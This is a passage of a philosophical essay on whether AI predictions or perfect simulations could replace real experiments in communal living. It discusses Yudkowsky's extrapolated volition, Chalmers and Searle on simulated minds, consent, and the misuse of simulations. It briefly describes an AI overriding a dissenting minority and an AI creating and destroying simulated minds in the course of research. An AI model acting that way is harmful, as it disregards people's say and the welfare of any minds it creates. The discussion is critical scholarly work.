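The teacher's decision is harder. Suppose the AI predicts that after 20 years in the village she would be glad she had joined, and that after 20 years outside it she would be glad she had not. Both future versions of her would know more than she does now, but they would disagree. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, when people's future wishes depend on choices they have not yet made, the AI should leave their options open and wait. So in the cases that trouble Paul most, the AI's answer may be that the teacher has to decide for herself.

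The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. If the hunter-gatherer knew everything the scientist knows, he might want to solve the puzzle too. It is hard to say whether that knowledge would reveal what he had really wanted or replace his wishes with somebody else's.

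Even when the AI reaches a clear verdict, the people concerned may have no reason to accept it. On Anderson's account, a conception of the good passes the test only if the person living by it finds it compelling. An AI could be right that the village is good for a member who can't see why, but its verdict would not help her understand her life the way Mill's new view helped him understand his.

One reply is that people sensibly accept conclusions they did not reach themselves. A patient takes a drug because her doctor recommends it, without understanding the chemistry. But she and the doctor already agree that she should get well, and she can check how other patients did. The villagers, by contrast, are trying to find out what they should aim for.

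A better reply is that the AI could explain its reasons. If the member thinks them over and agrees, she has reached the verdict herself and may have avoided years of unhappiness. This would be a great benefit wherever an explanation is enough, but it would not help with anything she could understand only by living in the village.

Yudkowsky puts strict limits on his own idea. He says that between human beings, if someone hears the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are too bad at guessing what is good for others and too fond of interfering. He writes that even the AI's conclusions would have "no moral authority". He also did not want the AI to argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they might stop working out their own philosophies. Eventually they might ask what their wiser selves would think and learn that those selves also knew no method except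 asking.

He would give more weight to warnings than to recommendations, especially when the people concerned could not yet understand the reasons. This is sensible for the village too. If a trustworthy AI predicted that most members would bitterly regret selling their homes, they should probably rent them out for a year instead, even if nobody could explain the regret. But a prediction that they would love the village for reasons they could not yet grasp would not by itself justify selling.

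The AI in Yudkowsky's proposal would act on its conclusions, and people who disagreed could not leave. He conceded that if 80 per cent of humanity wanted one thing and 20 per cent another, the majority might take away the minority's say. He was unwilling to write a list of rights into the system because he expected to get some wrong. As a safeguard, he suggested a final judge who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off before it started. In Nozick's framework, the 20 per cent could leave and found their own community.

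Real communities have no more authority than an AI to judge a way of life for people who took no part in the judgement. The kibbutz founders believed in the children's houses, but the children who grew up in them did not have to agree. The teacher does not have to join the village just because 150 of its 200 members are delighted with it. Their opinion is better evidence than a forecast of it, since they have lived the life they are judging, but she might still feel as the other 50 do.

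## Whether a perfect simulation would itself be a community

In *The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good* (1965), the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem imagined a simulated society that nobody could tell from a real one. Trurl, an inventor, meets Excelsius, a tyrant whose subjects have driven him into exile. Excelsius wants his throne back, but Trurl will not put real people in his power again. Trurl instead builds him a model kingdom in a box about three feet long, with towns, armies and traitors, and controls for taxes and wars. A year in the kingdom takes hardly a minute outside.

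Trurl goes home pleased to have satisfied the king without hurting anyone, but his friend Klapaucius is appalled. Trurl protests that the kingdom is only a model, and that things happen in it only because he programmed them. Klapaucius replies that the two of them are also just electrons in motion, and that "a sufferer is one who behaves like a sufferer". He challenges Trurl to prove that the king's new subjects feel nothing. Trurl can't, because he deliberately built the kingdom to make such a proof impossible. Otherwise the king would eventually have noticed that he was ruling puppets.

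Trurl simulated a society for one of the reasons that people give today, which is to spare real people. Suppose that a simulation of the income-sharing village overcame every earlier objection and matched the real village in everything an observer could check. Its founders would face a dilemma:

1. Matching the villagers exactly either requires minds like theirs or does not.
2. If it does, the simulated villagers have interests, and their life goes well or badly for them. Somebody has lived the experiment after all.
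3. If it does not, the simulation shows how villagers behave, but life in it is neither good nor bad for anyone. It therefore can't show whether the life is worth living.
4. So even a perfect simulation either is an experiment in living or fails to replace one.

### Chalmers and Searle on simulated minds

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks a simulated brain would be conscious. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that pass on exactly the same signals. If the person were a villager with a bad back, she would go on complaining about it just as before.

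By the end, her pain has either survived, vanished suddenly or faded away. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron among billions made the difference between agony and no pain. If it faded, there was a time when she felt only a slight ache but sincerely insisted that it was agony, though she was reasoning perfectly well. Chalmers finds both possibilities very implausible and concludes that the pain survives.

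Even if Chalmers is right about the chips, his argument may not apply to the simulated village. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar materials can do what neurons do. A computer program is also less like a brain than the chips are, because the chips send real signals to the villager's muscles, while an ordinary computer only updates numbers that represent those signals. Chalmers answers in *Précis of Reality+* that a physical system runs a program only if its parts affect one another in the right pattern, so a simulated brain has a causal structure too.

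Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, denies that the right pattern is enough to produce a mind. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle then gives the man a system of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When the man turns the taps in the right order, the correct answers come out. Searle says that there is still no understanding anywhere, because the pipes reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity without its power to produce a mind, just as a simulated rainstorm reproduces the pattern of a storm without making anyone wet.

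The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The same reply suits the village, because the question there is whether a simulated villager resents idlers, not whether the computer's processor does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the whole system and work outdoors, and would still not understand Chinese. His critics can reply that the man's head would then contain a second mind whose thoughts he does not share, which Searle finds absurd.

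The rainstorm comparison does not settle the question, because some things do survive simulation. A simulated abacus still gives correct sums, even though simulated rain gets nobody wet. Searle thinks pain is like rain or milk, which no program can produce, while Chalmers thinks it is more like the sums. Experiments on behaviour can't decide between them, because both expect a simulated villager to complain of pain just as a real one would.

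Other experts are divided too. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts that experiences like ours could exist in a variety of non-biological systems. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively claim that a sufficiently accurate copy of a human brain would be conscious. They add that it is not obvious whether present AI systems are conscious to any degree.

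### Accurate behaviour without a mind

Chalmers's argument is about copying a brain, but the village's founders need only the behaviour, and there may be other ways to produce it. Actors behave like sufferers without suffering, so Klapaucius was wrong to say that whoever behaves like a sufferer is one. Bostrom and Shulman accept that a contented digital mind could play characters in pain, as a human actor does. Language-model agents are still far from matching people exactly, but they might work like this, since a single model writes the words of all 200 villagers and need not share the feelings of any of them.

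Bostrom and Shulman warn that an actor might play a part by modeling the character in such detail that the character itself suffers, even though the actor does not. The risk probably depends on how much the founders want to know. A simulation may need only a few facts about a villager's savings and friends to predict that she will leave in her third year, but it might have to do most of what her brain does to produce every word she would say over five years. Nobody knows at what level of detail between these two a mind would begin, but the founders have a moral reason to stop well short of a perfect match if a rougher one would answer their question.

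If Searle is right, they need not worry, since even a perfect simulation could lack conscious experience. The third premise would then count against them, but it is too strong. Suppose a teacher would be miserable after five years in the village and would tell anyone who asked. A perfect simulation of her would give the same answer without being miserable. The founders would learn how the real teacher would feel without making anyone feel that way. The simulation would not reveal any unhappiness she hid from everybody, but neither would interviews in a real village.

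A simulation with no minds in it would not let the teacher judge the life by living it, but outsiders could learn nearly as much from it as from a real village. The strongest case for replacing real communities therefore depends on whether human behaviour can be reproduced exactly without a mind, which nobody can currently check.

### Harm inside the computation

If the simulated villagers do have minds, they form a real community. Chalmers argues in his *Précis* that objects and events in a virtual world are real, and that life in a sufficiently rich one is about as valuable as ordinary life. He compares it to life on another planet that engineers have made habitable, where the settlers' surroundings are artificial but their lives are no less worthwhile. His view is especially plausible for what matters most in the village. Simulated bread would feed only simulated people, but if two conscious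 villagers make a promise or quarrel over a holiday, it is hard to see what their promise or quarrel would lack.

The villagers' welfare would then matter as well. In *Reality+*, Chalmers considers an intelligence agency that simulates human brains and tortures them to see how people react. He thinks this would be horrific if the simulated people were conscious, and perhaps acceptable if they were not. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that a being's interests count only if it can suffer or enjoy things. Chalmers thinks any kind of consciousness is enough for a being to matter morally. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill a being who thinks and perceives but never feels pleasure or pain, just to save an hour on the way to work.

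In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) suggests avoiding the harm by experimenting on simulated subjects who are unconscious or have only pleasant experiences. This might work for testing some drugs, but it would not work for conscious villagers. If they could have only pleasant experiences, the founders would never learn from them that equal shares make some members miserable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of minds inside a computation "mind crime". *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to his book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. Like Trurl, the AI could do this out of carelessness about what its model contains, without hating anyone.

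Screening ideas by simulation would lose much of its moral appeal if the simulated people were conscious. Suppose again that only 10 of 1,000 proposed ways of life would improve on existing practice. A perfect simulation would find those 10 without putting any real person through the other 990. But if each simulated village had 200 conscious members and ran for five years, 198,000 people would live through the 990 failures, for 990,000 years in total. Some of these villages would be dull and others miserable. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a mind faster does not shorten its experience, so the members would still live through all those years even if the computer finished overnight. They also hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, so each time a researcher restarted the village to change one rule, another 200 people would have to live there.

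People might run simulations that contain conscious minds without realising it. Saad estimates a 60 per cent chance that large simulations of this kind will become feasible, if nothing halts technological progress in the next century. If they do become feasible, he estimates a chance of about 40 per cent that people will run them on a large scale without believing that they contain conscious minds. The chance of both is therefore about 24 per cent. These figures are one philosopher's guesses, but with so many lives involved, even a much smaller chance would be a reason for caution.

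### Consent

Mill's defence of experiments in living relied on volunteers who accept the risk for themselves. Members of a real village can usually choose to join and to leave, though leaving may be very hard. Simulated members would be created for the test, so they could not agree to it beforehand. They might remember signing the constitution, but those memories would be part of the simulation's starting conditions.

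The researchers could not consent for them either. Bostrom's *The Interests of Digital Minds* contrasts a pile of pebbles with a dog. Kicking over the pile may wrong the person who stacked it, but not the pebbles. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, even if its owner allows it. Likewise, a company could own the computer and every program on it and still have no right to make the villagers miserable.

Children born in a real commune do not choose it either, as the kibbutz showed. But they can leave when they grow up, and their lives continue if the commune closes. When a simulation ends, its members may end with it. In Lem's story, the subjects escape by breaking through the walls of the box. A more considerate designer could build a pleasant simulated town for anyone who wanted to leave the village, and keep the members running after the researchers had their results. This would answer much of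 the objection that members cannot leave, but it would make the experiment more expensive.

The founders might also copy volunteers. This would be better than inventing people, since each copy would remember a genuine decision. But the volunteer agreed knowing that she would carry on with her old life, while the copy would wake up to find that she no longer had her house or her husband.

It would also be hard to inform the simulated villagers without making them behave differently from the real ones. Real villagers know that their village is real. If the simulated ones know that they are in a simulation, they may stop caring about the harvest, and if they don't know, their consent is not informed. The founders could tell everyone, real and simulated, that they might be in a simulation. But with 1,000 simulated villages and one real one, every villager would have good reason to think that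 she was simulated. The real villagers might then stop caring about the harvest too, and the simulation would accurately match a village that was no longer the kind the founders wanted to study.

A designer might instead create people who are delighted to take part. Similarly, when Trurl decides to rescue the kingdom by holding an election, Klapaucius points out that voting would do no good because Trurl programmed all the subjects to be feudal lords or shiftless vassals. Bostrom and Shulman agree that consent is weak protection if someone has engineered it, and they think people should try not to make minds that will probably be miserable, even if those minds would be glad to exist. And if the villagers were designed to be content, the founders could not learn from them whether ordinary people would be content.

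### Using the model against the people it represents

An accurate simulation could also harm the real villagers, whether or not anyone suffers inside it. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, give the example of a simulated crowd at a large event, which could help organisers plan an evacuation or help an attacker work out how to do the most damage. A simulation of a country's immigrants could likewise help officials design better services or find the most effective way to deport people.

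Suppose a hostile council wants to close the village, which needs at least 150 of its 200 members to keep going. The 51 members most willing to leave would each accept a different sum, spread evenly from almost nothing to $4,000. If the council makes one public offer, it has to pay all of them $4,000, or $204,000 in total. An accurate simulation of each member would let it break up the village for about half that, $102,000, by privately offering each of the 51 just enough to leave.

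Luo and colleagues are equally worried about honest mistakes, since nobody can check a forecast about a policy that no one goes on to adopt. They set three preconditions for using simulations in policy:

- **Do not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral findings.** Records of how these groups behave partly reflect past discrimination, so a model that fits the records can pass the discrimination on as a technical result. Later modellers may then use that result as their baseline. Researchers should check such models against what the communities themselves report, and state what the models leave out.
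- **Do not simulate a population without its participation.** People should help to choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure before anyone builds the model. They should also get the results in plain language and have a formal chance to dispute them. Asking for comments at the end is not enough.
- **Do not simulate without accountability.** The public record should show who commissioned the simulation and who made each important choice. Whoever commissions it should not control its validation, and people whom it affects need a way to challenge its use.

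Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish reports on how they built and tested each simulation and how people have used it, and to keep those reports up to date.

These are sensible rules for an official who wants to get things right. One of them goes too far, because it counts any disagreement between a model and a community's own reports as a failure of the model. People are sometimes wrong about themselves, and a villager who says she will never leave may move away within a year. The rules would also do little to stop a government that wanted to exclude immigrants, since it probably wouldn't invite them to help design the simulation. Luo and colleagues expect even voluntary guidelines to have some effect, because few people work in the field yet. Against a hostile government, a legal right to challenge the simulation in court would be better protection.

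Luo and colleagues wrote their preconditions for the people a simulation represents. If the simulated villagers had minds, the simulation would affect them most, and nobody could ask them to help design it before they existed.
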